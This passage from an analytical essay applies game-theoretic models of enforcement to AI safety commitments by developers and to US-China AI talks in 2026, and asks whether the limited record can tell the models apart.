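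A voluntary promise might still become enforceable indirectly. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised an outside audit and then skipped it could be accused of deception. That would resemble the race model with voluntary pledges, in which an institution punishes only those who break their word. It would also share that model's weakness in an industry with a few large players, since a company that never made a pledge could not be punished for breaking one.

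State enforcement makes the number of developers less important, because a law's penalties don't weaken as it covers more companies. The law's effect then depends on whether the state detects violations and is willing to act on them. The decision to act may fall to a few officials, who watch other governments as well as companies.

### Two states as players

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to start a dialogue that would meet by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the dialogue's aims, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other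 to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on safety risks. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

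In the example, a lone enforcer is ahead from the start when there are only two players. Yet neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced a penalty for unsafe development in the other country. The American restriction on chips does impose losses, but it applies no matter how safe the Chinese developers are. It resembles the example's attacks unrelated to safety, which bring a relative gain even more easily than enforcement does.

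Trump expressed concern about rank in September when he said, according to The Straits Times, that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a government could restrict chips for military reasons even if it cared nothing about relative success in the AI market, so the spite effect isn't the only possible explanation for chip restrictions.

The replicator equation is of little use for modelling two governments, since neither can learn much by imitating the other's success. Their behaviour is closer to a repeated game. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Shenzhen was the leaders' third meeting of 2026 and that a fourth is expected in December, so each side has frequent chances to respond to the other. An incident channel could help them respond if governments report their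 own failures. The talks have not produced a public inspection system, and a promise to keep humans in control of military decisions would be especially hard to check from outside.

The two populations also affect each other. Amodei's plan for companies to slow down depends on China not overtaking the United States, so what American developers can accept depends partly on what the two governments agree. A model with five developers and a fixed σ omits this dependence. If the governments failed to agree, a developer might face a higher τ and a government less willing to sanction anyone, both of which raise the threshold for enforcement.

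### Whether so few cases can tell the models apart

A sceptic could object that every model fits this record. There is only one industry, its policies go back about three years, and several developers often respond to the same event. The spread of safety frameworks could be imitation, separate calculation or anticipation, and there is no comparison group to show which.

The objection is correct for the updating rules. Suppose two of five developers enforce and one of those two reconsiders. At β = 1, a developer that calculates its own payoff stops enforcing with probability 0.59. One that compares itself with a randomly chosen rival stops with probability 0.26, because it has a three-quarters chance of drawing an unconstrained rival and then copies that rival 35 percent of the time. On average, it would take 12 or 13 independent decisions of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of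 the true rule. The real industry has produced none, because no developer is known to be an enforcer.

The other premises need less evidence. Counting the companies is enough to show that the population is small, and the chip restrictions show that one player can noticeably harm others. Premise 4 is that no developer anticipates how others will respond, so a single clear exception refutes it. Anthropic is such an exception, because in its policy it planned for a reaction by rivals that had not yet occurred.

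Companies can give reasons that flatter them, and "our rivals would overtake us" is a convenient reason for dropping a burdensome promise. If Anthropic simply wanted fewer restrictions and chose this explanation afterwards, the conditional commitments would be worth little, but the company would still have been thinking about how its announcement would look to others. Much of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, which publishes more of its reasoning than most, so the record is weaker evidence about the other four.

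The accord's deadlines may provide a better test. If one signatory fails to hire an auditor, imitators would wait to see whether it prospers and then perhaps do the same. Developers that consider only their own payoffs would drop their auditors if they decided the auditors weren't worth having, whether or not the first company prospered. Developers with foresight would have a reason to respond at once, before a second company followed.
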